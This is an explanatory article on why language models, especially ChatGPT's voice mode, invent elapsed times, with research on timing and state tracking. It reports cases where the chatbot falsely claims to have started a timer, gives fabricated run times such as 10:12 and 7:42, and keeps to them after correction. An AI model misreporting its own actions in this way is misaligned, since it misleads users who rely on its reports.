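# Why voice chatbots invent elapsed times, and what this shows about timing and state-tracking in language models

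## How a language model answers, and what keeping time requires

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Most people type to them, but several can now hold spoken conversations. In spring 2026 a widely shared video showed ChatGPT's voice mode inventing a time for a mile run that had lasted only seconds. Language models make similar-looking errors when they miscount the letters in a word, lose the score of a game, misjudge how long a conversation took, or claim to have completed tasks that no software carried out. These errors have different causes. Sometimes the model never receives the information it needs. Sometimes it receives the information but computes with it unreliably. In other cases, training has favoured a confident answer where "I can't tell" would have been correct.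 Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in models that handle sound directly, a short slice of audio. The word "stopwatch" may be one token or two, depending on the model's vocabulary. The model's context is everything it can read at a given moment: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any results other software has sent back. Its only other source of information is what training stored in the network.

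The network turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position using information from the positions before it. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 passes, each using the tokens already written.

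No clock feeds into a forward pass. The network receives the order of the tokens, but their order carries no trace of the pauses between them. The machine that runs the network has a clock, of course, but its reading stays out of the calculation unless some software writes it into the context. It follows that two contexts that match token for token give the same probabilities, whatever happened in the world while they were being put together. Suppose a runner types "start", runs a mile and types "stop". If no software adds the time, the context after eight minutes is identical to the context after eight seconds, and a cleverer network would be no better at separating the two. (Voice models that take in sound without a break are a partial exception, since silence too can reach them as tokens.)

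The model also does not count the minutes while the runner is away. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, divide a model's operation into a standby state, when it awaits input and computes nothing, and an active state, which lasts from when the input arrives until the reply ends. During standby, the servers process other people's requests. They may also store intermediate results from the runner's conversation to save work later, but those results do not change until the conversation resumes.

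What a model does have is length. Wang and colleagues distinguish token time, which is length measured in tokens, from wall-clock time, which is physical time as a clock measures it, and they connect the two with a simple product:

*wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token*

A model takes roughly the same time to generate each token. At 0.02 seconds per token, a reply of 500 tokens takes ten seconds, so a model with a figure for its speed could in principle calculate how long it had been writing. It can't calculate the user's time this way, because it receives the user's words without the delay before them, and the length of a message doesn't indicate how long the user took. A user might think for ten minutes and type six words, or paste in six pages within a second.

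### Chain of thought and tool calls

A model has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. A chain of thought gets around this limit by writing intermediate steps into the context, where later passes can read them. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 may write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Many current models write such steps at length before the answer that the user sees, and their makers let customers choose how much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety document for the model of that name, therefore reports performance as a curve over "reasoning effort" instead of as a single score. Extra steps help with a calculation when its inputs are present, but they cannot supply a missing input, such as the time at which somebody started running.

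The model needs a tool call for that, a structured request that other software carries out, returning the result to the context. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives an example in which an application sends the model the question "what is the weather in Paris?" and a description of a tool named `get_weather`. The model responds with a call to `get_weather` that gives Paris as the location. The application, not the model, runs the code and gets a result such as `{"temperature": "25", "unit": "C"}`. It then sends the question, the call and the result to the model in a second request, and the model writes that the weather in Paris today is 25C.

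The list of available tools reaches the model as text and takes up part of its context length. According to OpenAI, the model by default determines how many tool calls to make, and may make none. So an application can provide a working clock and the model may still reply without checking it. The sentence "I've started the timer" is a string of tokens, not a tool call, and the model can produce it whether or not any timer exists.

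### What a stopwatch and a countdown need

Elapsed time is the wall-clock time between two events, such as "start" and "stop". To measure it, a stopwatch must record the start time, read a clock at the stop, and subtract the first time from the second. If the start came at 14:03:10 and the stop at 14:11:52, the elapsed time is 8 minutes and 42 seconds.

Timing a run takes two clock readings, one at the start and one at the finish. A person who writes down the start time can sleep through most of the run and still time it correctly if he is awake for the finish. A language model can also time a run despite being idle between requests, but it needs both readings. When the runner comes back, the word "start" is still in the context, with no time attached to it. Software around the model can fix this by adding a timestamp, a written date and time, to each message, or the model can call a clock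 tool at both the start and the finish. If it calls the tool only at the finish, it gets a reading such as 14:11:52 but has no start time to subtract from it.

The answer's accuracy also depends on the readings. If timestamps omit the seconds, a run from 14:03 to 14:11 looks like eight minutes but may have taken anywhere from just over seven to just under nine. A timestamp also marks when the message arrived, so if a runner takes a few seconds to get out his phone at the finish, those seconds are added to his time. These are ordinary measurement errors, which hand-held stopwatches also have. A number with no readings behind it is a fabrication, which here means a specific statement presented as measured or done when nothing in the system measured or did it, regardless of intent.

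A countdown also requires something that acts when the time is up, without being asked. A language model that has finished its reply runs no further forward pass until a new request arrives, and a clock tool does not change that. If a user asks for a reminder in ten minutes and checks back after fifteen, a model with a clock and a recorded start time can reply that the time ran out five minutes ago, but it cannot alert him at the ten-minute mark on its own. Software outside the model has to run the timer, then either sound the alarm directly or send the model a new request at the set time.

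In theory, a model could keep time by generating filler tokens continuously. At 0.02 seconds per token, ten minutes would take 30,000 tokens. But as Wang and colleagues point out, a text model cannot take in new outside input while it is generating, so it could not register a user's "stop" until it finished. Its timing would also drift whenever the servers slowed down.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

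Measuring elapsed time, knowing the date, reading a clock face in a picture and estimating how long an activity usually takes are separate abilities, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

**Knowing the date.** Training gives a model information about the world up to some point, and nothing in the network keeps track of the time that passes after that. A chatbot that gives today's date correctly has usually read it in its context, where the software put it, or looked it up with a tool. The date alone can't be used to time the runner, because it is the same at the start and end of the mile.

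A picture of a clock face contains the time, but language models often misread it. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 analogue clock faces, in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of them correctly, compared with 89.1% for people. *Technical Performance*, from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, put the best model at 50.6%. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7% by September 2026, compared with 90.7% for people.

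Models have more trouble reading the clock face than doing arithmetic. The test also asks them to add or subtract an interval, turn a hand through a given angle and convert between time zones. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported that models that had read the face correctly almost always got these questions right too. This is some evidence that a model could do the subtraction a stopwatch does. But a runner who says "start" and "stop" has not shown the model a clock, so it has no readings to subtract.

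**Estimating a usual duration.** Books, forums and training plans contain many running times, so a model trained on them can say without a clock that many recreational runners take around eight to twelve minutes to run a mile. This is general knowledge, and it doesn't tell the model how long a particular run took. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of earlier research, which had tested models on ordering events, understanding expressions of time and computing durations. They argue that good results on such tasks leave open whether a model has any awareness of time passing in the physical world.

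In conversation, a usual duration and a measured one are hard to tell apart because both are given in minutes and seconds. Changing the length of the event shows which one a chatbot is giving. If a runner stops after five seconds, a measurement drops to five seconds, while an estimate for a mile does not change. In ordinary use, the error can go unnoticed because the estimate may be close to the real time. If a chatbot without a clock said "nine minutes and four seconds" to a runner who really did take nine minutes, the runner would have little reason to doubt it.

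### Keeping a running score

State tracking means keeping a value, such as a football score, correct while a series of events changes it. Suppose the home side scores, the away side scores, the home side scores again, the referee cancels that last goal, and the away side scores. The score goes from 0–0 to 1–0, 1–1, 2–1, back to 1–1, and finally to 1–2. Someone who misses the cancellation ends up with 2–2.

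If a user types in these events and the model answers 2–2, it has computed the wrong result even though every event was in the context. The mile time has a different cause, because a clock reading is a state that changes outside the conversation, and the model cannot work out those changes from the text alone.

Working carefully does help a model track the football score. A model that answers in one step has to compute the score from the whole series of events in a single forward pass, but if it writes down the new score after each event, it only has to make one small update at a time to a figure it can read back. This works only while the figure remains in the context, which depends partly on the surrounding software, because that software may discard the model's earlier reasoning between requests.

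Such choices can have a large effect. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports results on a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that a model plays move by move. With the benchmark's official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set of games. It scored 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two settings, one that retains the model's earlier reasoning and one that condenses older material as the context fills up. OpenAI reports the gain for both settings together, and the games require much besides state tracking, so the result doesn't show that better state tracking caused the whole gain.

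## The mile run that ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have timed

The man in the video is a 28-year-old American comedian who calls himself Husk. In most of his sketches he talks to ChatGPT in voice mode, gives it an absurd scenario or an easy task, and films the reply. CzechCrunch's *Baví miliony lidí tím, jak zesměšňuje AI* reports that he used to work as a gardener and his most popular videos have reached 22 million views. By April 2026 he had over 15 million likes on TikTok, according to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026).

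### The first run

Husk asks ChatGPT to time him over a mile and gives the starting signal. He disappears, comes back and says he has finished. Sherman (2026), in *ChatGPT’s hilarious timer fiasco*, puts the gap at about five seconds, while other reports say only that it was a few seconds. In the fullest version of the dialogue, on the website Calfkicker, ChatGPT welcomes Husk back and tells him that he "clocked in at around 10 minutes and 12 seconds".

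He gives it several chances to take this back. When he says he was surely faster, ChatGPT answers that a run can feel faster in the moment. When he suggests it took him two seconds, ChatGPT says it is giving him "the real time". According to Landymore, in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, Husk tells the chatbot it's okay to admit it can't do this, and it replies that it is doing its best. When he asks once more whether it got ten minutes, it answers "Yup!"

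ChatGPT's later replies need a different explanation from its first. When it gave the time as 10 minutes 12 seconds, it may have had no information about how long Husk had been away. Once he said the run had taken two seconds, his account was in the context, but ChatGPT still kept to its figure. A missing clock can explain why the number was wrong, but not why ChatGPT defended it, which probably has more to do with training.

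The video shows a fabrication, but it doesn't support Sherman's conclusion that ChatGPT "was programmed to lie" about having a timer. A model that has learned to continue conversations in a helpful tone can make something up without anyone at OpenAI telling it to deceive.

### Altman's explanation

The journalist Laurie Segall asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the video on her podcast *Mostly Human*. iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026) dates the interview's release to 2 April. The long interview was mostly about other subjects. Mostly Human's episode description, *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*, lists a military contract, job losses and parenthood, but not the timer.

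Segall asked Altman whether he needed to show the clip to his product team. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* quotes his reply as "No, no, that's a known issue." Calfkicker has "non-issue" instead, which would make the reply much more dismissive. "Known issue" is almost certainly right, because Landymore and Axios also have it and Altman went on to explain the fault and guess when OpenAI would fix it.

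Altman explained that the voice model "doesn't have the tools to, like, start a timer". He said OpenAI would "add the intelligence into the voice models" and predicted "Maybe another year before something like that works well". Press reports made this sound firmer. Axios wrote that the problem would take a year to fix, and Sherman wrote that ChatGPT would be unable to set a timer by voice for another year. Altman was guessing when the feature would work *well*, so a worse version could come sooner. A year from the interview is about April 2027.

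Altman explained why the voice model couldn't time the run, but not why it claimed that it had. As Landymore objects, if the model has no timer, it ought to turn the request down.

### The second run

Husk then got ChatGPT to confirm that it could keep time, which it called "just a basic part of what I can do", and played it the clip of Altman's answer. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT responded that "some voice models might not have all the capabilities, but I do". The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature* adds that Husk told ChatGPT that Altman meant this model specifically, and that ChatGPT still claimed it could keep time. ChatGPT also denied that Altman was lying.

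So Husk asked it to time another mile. Without leaving his chair, he said almost immediately that he had finished, and ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

In the second conversation, the model had just received a statement from the head of the company that it had no timer, and it had apparently recognised who was speaking, but its claims didn't change. On this point, the conversation is stronger evidence than the first, in which the context may not have indicated whether the model had a timer.

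The two figures are also worth comparing. Both "runs" lasted a matter of seconds, yet the times differ by two and a half minutes. A faulty stopwatch might be wrong by a constant amount or might run fast, but it would have to be a very odd one to turn two such short gaps into these two results. Random choice among plausible answers would produce this kind of difference easily. (The wording of the two conversations differed as well, so randomness need not be the whole reason.)

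### A ten-minute timer that never went off

At least one journalist got a similar result without Husk's involvement. In the Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, Amanda Caswell describes telling ChatGPT's voice mode that she was baking cookies and asking for a ten-minute timer. It replied that it had started one and would let her know when the time was up. After thirty minutes she had received no alert, and when she questioned the chatbot, it assured her that it had timed the ten minutes perfectly.

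Husk had asked for a stopwatch, while Caswell asked for a countdown, which also needs software that can act unprompted when the time is up. The reply included a false statement ("I've started") and a promise that, as far as anyone could tell, no part of the system could keep. Hardly any time passed in Husk's test. Time really did pass in Caswell's, but the answer was no better.

She was a different user with an ordinary request, so the false claims probably didn't come from something peculiar to Husk's account or from the way he baited the chatbot. But the article describes this one countdown in detail and doesn't give the number of attempts, despite a subheading stating that ChatGPT "fails every time".

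### How much the videos can establish

These recordings can't establish an error rate, because Husk chooses which ones to publish and a chatbot declining to time a run makes a dull video. If ChatGPT had replied in nineteen of twenty attempts that it had no timer, his audience might still have seen only the other one. Axios notes that footage of AI looking stupid spreads much faster than footage of it working, which further skews what most viewers see. Measuring an error rate would require making the same request many times, with gaps of different lengths, and counting every reply, including refusals.

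CzechCrunch reports that Husk told Wired he had turned down OpenAI's offers, including paid work and early access to a fix in return for his account details. That makes him independent of the company, but he still has an interest in the chatbot's mistakes because he makes his living from them. The staging matters less, since the very short gap made the error visible.

The videos also show only one product at one time, and it was not a very good one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out on 10 April that OpenAI's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its users probably assumed, from the era of GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. His evidence was that the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff when asked. A chatbot's description of itself is not the best evidence, especially when the same product had wrongly claimed to have a timer. But the researcher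 Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, had the same impression and called this voice mode "slightly orphaned" next to OpenAI's paid coding model.

OpenAI has since released a successor. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), published on 8 July, credits the new design with "a better sense of time" but reports no test of it. The next day, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that the new model had failed Husk's challenge to count the letter E in "seventeen", which doesn't test whether it can time a run.

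The videos alone show only that an ageing product made false claims on a few occasions. There is a separate argument, independent of the videos, that even a far better model could not have given Husk his time.

### The same words, five seconds or ten minutes apart

Two conversations could have the same words and differ only in how long the runner is away. In both, the runner says "I'm going to run a mile. Time me. Go," and the chatbot replies "Okay, I'm timing you." Later the runner says "I'm back. What was my time?"

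| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Runner says "Go" | 14:03:10 | 14:03:10 |
| Runner says "I'm back" | 14:03:15 | 14:13:10 |
| Correct answer | 5 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Words in the model's context | the same as in B | the same as in A |

Now suppose that no timestamp and no silence reaches the model, so that the clock times in the table appear nowhere in its input. The two contexts then match token for token, and so do the probabilities that the model computes from them. For every possible answer,

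*P(answer | conversation A) = P(answer | conversation B)*

The model answers "five seconds" with some probability *p* and "ten minutes" with some probability *q*. These are different answers to the same input, so *p + q* can't be more than 1. The model is right with probability *p* in conversation A and *q* in conversation B. If the two conversations happen equally often, its average accuracy is (*p + q*)/2, which is at most half. A model that always says "ten minutes" reaches this limit, and so does one that chooses between the two answers by coin toss.

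The limit falls as the number of possible gaps grows. If the runner is equally likely to return after one minute, two minutes, and so on up to twenty, no model can name the right minute more than one time in twenty. This limit does not depend on the size of the network, the amount of training, or the length of the chain of thought.

A more intelligent model could make a better guess, for instance by using the fact that people who ask for a timed mile are more often away for ten minutes than for five seconds. It could also detect that it has no clock readings and answer "I can't tell", which is correct in both conversations, although no single figure is. But it could get the actual elapsed time only from a new input, such as the runner's answer if it asked him to look at his watch.

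The timer Altman mentioned would supply what the voice model lacked. He also spoke of adding "intelligence". If he meant only a more capable network, that would not supply what was missing, but he may have meant the ability to recognise when a timer is needed and use it.

The argument assumes that the software discarded the silence while the user ran. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that it did, and the videos would look the same either way. OpenAI explains that Advanced Voice Mode, the version of ChatGPT's voice feature that preceded GPT-Live, waited for the user to stop speaking, which it detected from silence. The announcement does not cover what happened to the silence afterwards. If it went into the context, the inputs for five seconds and ten minutes would have been very different, and the model would have failed to use information that it had.

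Other clues might also reach the model. Advanced Voice Mode processed sound directly instead of turning it into text first, so it could in principle have picked up a runner's heavy breathing, and two real conversations would then hardly ever match exactly. But panting shows only that a person has exerted himself, and is a poor guide to whether he ran for eight minutes or eleven. Husk had no reason to be out of breath, so his breathing should have counted against the answer ChatGPT gave. The time zone is even less help. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the feature uses the device's time zone to interpret words like "today", but the time zone and the date are the same at the start and end of the run.

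A new input is necessary but may not be enough. In another of Husk's sketches, which The Mary Sue describes, he falsely told ChatGPT that he had switched on an ugly face-morphing filter, and it agreed at once that he looked ugly. If the camera was on, as the joke suggests, the chatbot had a picture of his actual face and still accepted what he said. A model with a clock reading in its context might likewise accept a runner's description of his run.

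### Where 10:12 and 7:42 probably came from

Without a measurement, a language model can still produce whatever usually follows such a request. In its training text, when someone has asked another person to time a mile and then asks for the result, the next words are very often a time in minutes and seconds, usually close to the times people actually run. The first of Husk's times falls within the usual range for recreational runners, and the second is slightly faster. "Five seconds" is a very unlikely continuation because nobody has ever run a mile that fast.

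The oddly specific 12 and 42 seconds also fit this account. People usually report timed runs to the second, so a model that imitates such reports will include the seconds. The listener takes them as a sign that something was measured, whereas "about ten minutes" would have sounded like a guess.

This explanation is an inference, and nobody has published an analysis of the voice model's internals as it produced these figures. Husk asked for a mile both times, but the explanation could be tested by changing the distance and keeping the gap at five seconds. If the model supplies typical durations, it should report ten to twenty seconds for a 100-metre sprint and several hours for a marathon. For now the explanation rests on two invented figures that both look like mile times, Altman's statement that the model had no timer, and what is known in general about how language models choose their words.

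## Experiments on whether text models notice that time passes

The length of a text gives a rough indication of elapsed time even without a clock reading, because a long passage usually takes longer to write than a short one. Wang and colleagues propose a "token-time hypothesis", in which language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from a text's length and order how much time has passed in the world. They tested this with three tasks: comparing how long two replies took to generate, answering users who are in a hurry, and searching for a bomb before it explodes.

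### Text length as a measure of time

Token time converts to wall-clock time by the formula *T_wall = T_tok × V*, where *V* is the number of seconds per token. *V* differs between the text a model generates and the text a user sends.

For the model's own output, *V* is fairly steady, but its value depends on the hardware, and the prompt doesn't normally include it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. *V* then ranges from 0.02 to 0.1 seconds per token, so the model's estimate could be wrong by a factor of five even if it counted its tokens perfectly.

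*V* can take almost any value for the user's input. If the runner's message "I'm back. What was my time?" is eight tokens long, *V* is about 0.6 when he sends it five seconds after the model's last reply and 75 when he sends it after ten minutes. If he pastes in a 3,000-token article within two seconds, *V* is less than 0.001. The model could work out *V* only if it already knew how long he had taken, which is what it is meant to estimate. Wang and colleagues accept this, and their experiments mostly concern how long a model's own output takes.

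### Which reply took longer to generate?

In the first experiment, the researchers took 300 user prompts, each with two replies of very different lengths, from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They asked six openly available models which reply had taken longer to generate. Two of the models were small, two were large, and two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

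In the baseline setting, the model received only the two conversations and a statement that the same model had produced both replies at a constant speed. A second setting added a hint that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens, and a third gave the token counts as well. The remaining three settings included log entries showing when each reply started and finished. These timestamps either matched the lengths of the replies or contradicted them, so that the longer reply seemed to take less time. In the hardest setting, the model received contradictory timestamps together with the true token counts. When the two conflicted, Wang and colleagues counted the answer that followed the timestamps as correct.

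The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Text only | Hint | Token counts | Matching timestamps | Contradictory timestamps | Contradictory timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-8B | 79.7 | 83.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 83.8 | 84.5 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
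| Llama-70B | 91.3 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

In the baseline, where the models had only the text, all of them did better than chance. Their errors came partly from judging by content instead of length. When asked to explain their answers, the models cited text length in 53 to 74% of cases and mostly the difficulty of the subject in the rest. For five of the six models, answers that cited length were more often correct. When given the token counts, every model except Qwen-7B scored above 99%.

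A model that ignored the timestamps and always chose the longer reply would score zero when the timestamps and lengths conflicted. Qwen-7B scored close to zero, especially when it also had token counts, which pointed to the longer reply too. QwQ-32B followed the timestamps almost every time, which required it to subtract the start from the finish for each reply and compare the results. Llama-8B seems to have had trouble with this subtraction. When the timestamps matched the lengths, it cited them in 99% of its explanations, yet it did slightly worse than with no timestamps. This fault differs from the one in the mile run because Llama-8B had the clock readings but used them badly.

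### Answering a user who is in a hurry

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues asked the same six models each of 2,017 questions twice, once normally and once with an added sentence in which the user pleads for a quick answer. The questions came from the test sets OpenbookQA (everyday science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science).

The plea shortened the replies by an average of 10.6% on OpenbookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA-Diamond. Accuracy hardly changed on the two easier sets. On GPQA-Diamond it rose for all six models, by three or four percentage points for three of them and by less than half a point for the others. The largest cut was Qwen-72B's on OpenbookQA, from 206 tokens to 164, which would save the user a little over a second at 0.03 seconds per token.

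Wang and colleagues call this behaviour "temporal empathy". But a plea to hurry contains no information about how much time has passed, and a model can respond to it without relating tokens to seconds. As they note, it could do so just because "quick" and "brief" often occur together in its training text.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the model a ten-second deadline and varying the writing speed it is told it has. At 0.02 seconds per token it could write 500 tokens, and at 0.1 seconds only 100. A model that converts tokens into time should write far less at the slower speed, while one that only associates urgency with short answers should write about the same amount at both.

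### Searching for a bomb

The third experiment is a game called BombRush, in which the model has 300 simulated seconds to find a hidden bomb on an 8 × 8 grid with walls. It moves one square at a time and learns the bomb's direction and distance after each move. Every token it writes uses up some of the time. The researchers set a different rate for each model so that wordy models would not be at a disadvantage. Llama-70B's rate was 0.042 seconds per token, so a typical move of 287 tokens used about 12 seconds.

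A treasure hunt with no time limit served as a comparison. In a harder game, the bomb moves and the model has to give up a move to locate it. The four larger models played each version 100 times. QwQ-32B did best, finding the treasure 97 times, the fixed bomb 96 times and the moving bomb 90 times. Qwen-72B succeeded 89, 85 and 66 times, respectively.

As the countdown ran, Llama-70B and QwQ-32B wrote fewer tokens per move, which fits the idea that they were saving time. Qwen-72B, whose replies were short from the start, hardly changed. The DeepSeek model cut its replies after the first move in every version, including the treasure hunt, though it cut them more when there was a bomb. But averaged over whole games, all four models wrote more per move with a countdown than without one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the added difficulty. The time limit was also not very tight. In the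 standard bomb game, two of the models never ran out of time, and successful games ended with more than half the time left on average.

The game also kept time for the models. At every move it displayed the seconds remaining and the seconds spent on the previous move, and the instructions included a warning that long reasoning uses up time. So the game tests whether a model responds to a clock reading in its context. To test for a sense of time, the researchers would have had to hide the countdown. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares negotiations with and without updates on the remaining time, and finds that the updates changed the outcomes.

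Newer models also respond to a time limit in their instructions. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped sooner when its instructions set a four-hour limit than when they allowed more time. No run reached its limit, so the difference came only from the limit stated in the instructions.

### Perceiving time or inferring it from text

Wang and colleagues conclude that language models have some awareness of time passing, and that this awareness varies with their size and reasoning ability. Their results can also support the narrower conclusion that models draw sensible inferences about time from text.

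In the first experiment, another model had written the replies long before, and the context contained both in full. The model being tested could choose the longer one without perceiving how long either took, just as a person can look at two handwritten letters and say which probably took longer to write. The statement about constant speed made the inference even easier.

People also judge time by indirect evidence, such as how much they got done, so reliable inference might count as awareness, depending partly on how the word is defined. But a system can answer questions about duration well even if no time has passed for it. For example, in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of short stories about events of equal length and asked which event felt longer to the character. In one pair, a woman spends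 her evening either doing chores or watching a ceiling fan. In stories of this type, people chose the empty interval 70% of the time and the models 84%, though neither had lived through the events. Bao and Srikumar think a model's answer is a prediction of what would feel longer to a person, and does not reveal an internal timer.

The mile run helps distinguish these possibilities. If a chatbot perceived the passage of time, its answer should increase the longer the runner is away, even when the words stay the same. A model that receives identical input in both cases cannot do this. If it relied on token time, its answer should depend on how much text comes between "go" and "I'm back". A short exchange should produce an estimate of seconds, and pasting in a long article before the finish should raise it. If it inferred the time from the activity, it should give a typical time for a mile.

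ChatGPT gave Husk elapsed times of 10 minutes 12 seconds and 7 minutes 42 seconds after very short exchanges. At 0.03 seconds per token, even the shorter time would correspond to about 15,000 tokens. An estimate based on token time would have been much shorter and, by luck, more accurate. This suggests that a model able to relate text length to time won't necessarily do so when the text names an activity with a familiar duration. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis's clearest claims are about a model's own output, and ChatGPT's voice mode was not among the models tested.

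### Estimating how long their own work takes

A model's own work is a fairer test of the hypothesis, because *V* is steady there. Garikaparthi tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, on 68 tasks, from writing a trivial program to summarising technical documents. Each model estimated how long a task would take before starting it. Garikaparthi then measured the time from request to finished response, which ranged from about 1 to 90 seconds.

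The OpenAI models' estimates were far too high, with a median ratio of estimated to actual time of 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B typically underestimated, with median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78. The overestimate by a factor of four to seven reported in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the OpenAI models. Their estimates tended to be higher for tasks that took longer (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35), whereas the small models' estimates had no significant relation to the actual times.

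Garikaparthi attributes the high estimates to the models drawing on how long such tasks take people. A programmer may need several minutes for a function that GPT-5 writes in seconds. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median ratio fell from 7.8 to 3.8, mainly because the work took longer and so came closer to the estimate. Qwen3-8B generated three to five times as many tokens when it wrote a chain of thought first, but its estimates did not rise in proportion, so its median ratio fell to 0.59. A model that multiplied its expected number of tokens by *V* would have accounted for the extra text.

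Models are also poor at predicting how many tokens they will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to underestimate the tokens it would need for coding tasks. Putting such predictions into the formula with the right speed would give time estimates that are too low, but GPT-5's and GPT-4o's estimates were too high. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5 and GPT-4o didn't use the formula.

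Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, so he assembled 26 pairs that were harder to judge. In 11 of these, the task labeled as more difficult was supposed to finish sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. He concludes that it judged by how difficult a task sounded. This is plausible, but 11 pairs is a small sample, the two times in some pairs differed by less than a second, and the other three models got five or six right. Difficulty is also a reasonable guide to how long a task takes, and these pairs were chosen to be exceptions.

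The models' estimates were still unreliable after they had finished a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. GPT-4o also underestimated some longer tasks with tools, answering "30 seconds" when ten minutes had passed.

### Newer models

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), the most recent of these tests, covers much stronger models. It gave 222 tasks to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each working as an agent, meaning it could use tools and take many steps. It compared each model's forecast with a separate run that had no time limit.

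| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |

The errors mostly go in the same direction as GPT-5's. They look smaller, but the tasks were different and much longer. The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. But in an earlier trial on programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast around an hour and a half for most tasks, however long the tasks took.

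Human working times may still influence these forecasts, but the models do not simply repeat them. In another preliminary trial, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. These estimates allowed for the models being faster than people, but may have understated the difference. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a different failure, in which research agents stopped with much of their budget unused. It suggests a similar cause, that the agents learned from human data and are badly calibrated about what they can do in a few hours.

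Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the models how long finished tasks had taken. For 23 tasks, they varied how much evidence of time was available. When Sol could see the original session, its answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. But the session included log timestamps and tool-call durations, and many of the agents searched it for clock readings. After the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's to about 2.6.

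This is strong evidence against an internal clock, because a model that had sensed the time passing should not have needed the timestamps. It is weaker evidence against token time, because the stripped record also lacked the models' hidden reasoning. That made it shorter than what they had written, which would also have misled a model judging by length. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra, so the models could still make a fair estimate from the record of what they had done.

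The models also differed in how readily they gave a number without the cues. Astra's first reply contained no number in 29 of 46 cases, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. They did this 8 times with Fable and never with Sol, which made the largest errors.

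## Experiments that give agents the time and test whether they use it

A model that receives timestamps can calculate how long the user was away, but it must also identify when the gap matters and adjust its behavior. In several recent experiments, agents had access to the time but often failed to act on it.

### Deciding whether old information is still good

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an agent calls a tool again when a user returns to a conversation and asks a follow-up question about something the agent has already looked up. The agent can answer from the earlier result, which may be out of date, or repeat the call, which is wasteful if nothing has changed.

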